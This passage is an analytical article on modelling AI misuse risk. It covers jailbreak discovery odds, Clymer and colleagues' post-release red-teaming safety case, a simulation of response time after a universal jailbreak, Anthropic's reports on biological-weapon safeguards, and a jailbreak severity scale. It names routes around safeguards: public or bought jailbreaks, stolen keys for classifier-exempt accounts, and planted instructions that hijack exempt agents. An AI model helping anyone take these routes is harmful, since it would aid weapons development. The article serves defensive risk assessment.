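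The model also uses the same number of projects with and without the assistant. But people who would otherwise have thought a project hopeless could decide to try if they had a capable assistant. With the first safeguard in the earlier table, the expected number of successes is 0.069, compared with 0.048 without AI, so the uplift is 0.021. If the assistant doubled the number of projects, expected successes would rise to 0.138 and the uplift to 0.090, more than four times as much. Uplift is very sensitive to this assumption because it is the difference between two similar numbers.

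The weakest assumption is that projects are independent, because one person's discovery can help everyone. Adding up the projects' chances of success still gives the correct number of expected successes when projects affect each other, as long as each chance is correct. But a shared jailbreak changes all the chances at once. Suppose the project with a 10% chance owes its advantage to a jailbreak, and someone posts it online. If all 100 projects then had a 10% chance, expected successes would rise from about 0.2 to 10. The 90 projects that added little risk before would account for 90% of it. This is an upper limit, since a jailbreak doesn't give anyone laboratory skills or equipment.

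A small red team is unlikely to find a jailbreak before a large user base does. If each of a million users had a 1 in 100,000 chance of discovering it, at least one would almost certainly succeed, while a red team of 20 equally skilled people would have about a 0.02% chance. The user who finds it may have no harmful intentions and still share it.

Clymer and colleagues respond by continuing the tests after release. The red team can search the internet for jailbreaks and spend as much on the black market as a novice could. The developer also pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks itself if the price falls to what a novice might pay. It can then lower its estimate of E(r) as soon as a jailbreak becomes available, but only if it learns of the jailbreak roughly as early as attackers do.

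### Three months to respond

To see how much time that leaves, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that defeats the safeguards some time after release. In the simulation, projects start at random times. The annual risk rises slowly at first, because no project has got very far, and levels off after many months. When the jailbreak appears, the risk rises quickly towards a higher level.

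People partway through a project when a jailbreak occurs keep their progress. The simulation finds the point at which someone with the unprotected assistant would have had the same chance of success, then continues from there at the unprotected speed. With the first safeguard in the earlier table, someone 100 days into a project is as far along as they would be after 40 days with the unprotected assistant. If the jailbreak occurs on that day, their chance of having succeeded 60 days later is 1%, compared with about 0.4% if the safeguard had kept working.

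With the paper's example settings, the risk crossed the threshold three months after the jailbreak appeared. The developer promises to improve the safeguards or restrict access within one month of identifying a problem, so it has about two months to notice the jailbreak. If the jailbreak circulated privately for ten weeks before the developer heard of it, only about three weeks would remain before the risk crossed the threshold.

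The three-month lag depends on the settings chosen for the simulation, and it would be shorter if the risk were already close to the threshold. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't inspire any new projects. Most importantly, the lag exists only because the harm takes a long time to cause. The paper leaves open what to do about threats that someone could carry out within days, which may include many cyberattacks.

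### Anthropic's argument about biological weapons

Anthropic uses similar reasoning for its own models, though without the formula. The February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) considers individuals and small groups with limited resources who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. It rates the models' contribution to this risk as "very low but not negligible".

Anthropic expects that non-experts would need months to make a biological weapon, and help with dozens of queries over much of that time. That is fewer than the hundreds in Redwood Research's argument, but a jailbreak that works once would still not be enough. An attacker would need one that works on nearly every relevant question, keeps working and doesn't make the answers much worse. The company acknowledges that someone might instead get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out alone, and it is less confident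 in its safeguards if that is possible.

Anthropic considers publicly known jailbreaks the most likely route. An earlier analysis had predicted that a highly effective one would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Even within this limit, someone working on a 90-day project could have 9 to 18 days of access, enough for 27 to 54 useful answers at three a day. A person who checked every day for three months would probably find a working jailbreak, even though an attempt on any single day would usually fail.

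The results were much better than the limit. Between May 2025, when Anthropic introduced stronger classifiers, and February 2026, it learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak that got past them. Outside testers and its bounty programme, which has had more than 100 active participants a month, did find private ones. Most of these seemed to make the model's answers worse. Fixing them took longer than the company had hoped, and in the simulation above, jailbreaks lead to harm when repairs are slow.

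Anthropic also lists seven less likely routes, one of which it has redacted. These include finding a universal jailbreak alone and buying one. Anthropic considers buying unlikely partly because it pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, more than any novice in the safety case could offer. Two novices could together outbid it, but either could then report the jailbreak and claim the bounty, and each additional buyer makes the jailbreak less likely to stay secret.

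Someone could also misuse an account that Anthropic has exempted from the classifiers. One life-sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users have them. People with US Secret or Top Secret clearance can use a separate government service without the classifiers. Anthropic vets exempt customers and looks for leaked API keys, but anyone who stole an exempt customer's key would avoid spending most of the time that E(r) measures.

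The closest thing to a measurement of p_none and p_pre is a trial in which participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those with Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. The threshold for stronger protections was 2.8 times. The score had a margin of error of 13 points, so the true ratio could have been above or below the threshold. Anthropic applied the stronger protections anyway.

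Every participant made critical errors, so a score 2.5 times as high doesn't mean success is 2.5 times as likely. Two days of planning also can't show how much the model would help over several months. Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Opus 4.6, the most capable model the February report covers.

### What the August report changed

The August report raised February's rating because the earlier assessment had missed about 50,000 contractors whose conversations ran without biological classifiers. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had not considered their platforms a source of risk. In the formula, E(r) was much smaller for these contractors than for other users.

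Anthropic also put more weight on detecting persistent misuse. In February, it had given less priority to monitoring conversations after the fact because the results had not been useful enough to act on. By August, rud.is reports, it was moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days to detect harmful projects made up of requests that look harmless one at a time. That period would cover only a third of a 90-day project. Anthropic had already caught several attacks made through stolen accounts or keys, but only by comparing many requests.

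Two other developments affect how far to trust measurements of E(r). thezvi concludes from the August report that the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources are. If a bounty programme finds few jailbreaks, the reason may therefore be the participants' limited skill as much as the strength of the safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote the rules of a very broad classifier to let more harmless requests through. The company required the new version to resist jailbreaks too, but a developer has to measure E(r) again after any such change.

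One argument in the August report draws conclusions about a small group of actors from the behavior of a large one. It concerns the risk that an attacker might use planted instructions to hijack an AI agent that is exempt from the biology classifiers. According to rud.is, Anthropic reasons that if people could do this reliably, someone would already be hijacking ordinary agents on a large scale to get free use of the models. As far as anyone knows, nobody has done so. This is good evidence that no reliable method exists, but weaker evidence that a patient attacker couldn't hijack the one agent they need.

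Anthropic does give numbers for novel weapons, where the relevant actors are better-funded teams. thezvi reports that the company puts the chance that a given actor tries at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplied together, these give a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. The total estimates range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Both ends are ten times higher, which would be consistent with about ten such actors.

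The number of actors therefore matters as much as any of the three probabilities. If AI let 50 groups try instead of 10, the high estimate would rise from 2% to nearly 10% per decade. thezvi asks how many actors there are and how many times each can try, and also thinks the estimate for use is far too low.

The February report cites an estimate that Covid-19 did about $16 trillion of harm in the United States. Using that figure for D, the published range implies expected damage of between $80 million and $32 billion a year. These figures estimate the whole risk, and isolating AI's contribution would require a second calculation without AI.

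Anthropic also changed its capability threshold for novel weapons. According to The Next Web, the old wording covered models that could "significantly help" such actors, while the new one covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company says its models may already give significant uplift but do not meet the new definition. In the formula, p_post can be well above p_none long before a model replaces an expert, so a model below the new threshold could still add considerable risk.

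### Grading jailbreaks by how far they could spread

When a developer learns of a jailbreak, it has to decide how urgent the problem is. In 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which covers only cyberattacks. It scores four things:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different targets or tasks it works on.
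- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain it.

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets level 0 whatever its other scores are. Staff can raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, but cannot lower it.

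Capability gain roughly corresponds to the difference between p_pre and p_none, so it can disappear when p_none rises. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw. A jailbreak that let a model find it in December 2021, when supposedly no other tool could, would have been severe. A jailbreak that does so today gets level 0, because every scanner already detects the flaw. The highest score for capability gain requires expert-level answers or answers that greatly speed up experts, whereas the safety case by Clymer and colleagues counts only novices.

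The last two axes help show how many people could use a jailbreak. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero for discoverability, but it gets the maximum score once it is public. This change in score reflects the danger in the example of 100 projects, where a single post could increase expected successes fiftyfold.

The scale works less well when one actor is exceptionally dangerous. If only the project with a 10% chance had the jailbreak, discoverability could still be zero, even though that project accounted for half the risk. Staff could raise the level if they knew who had the jailbreak, but the developer often won't know.
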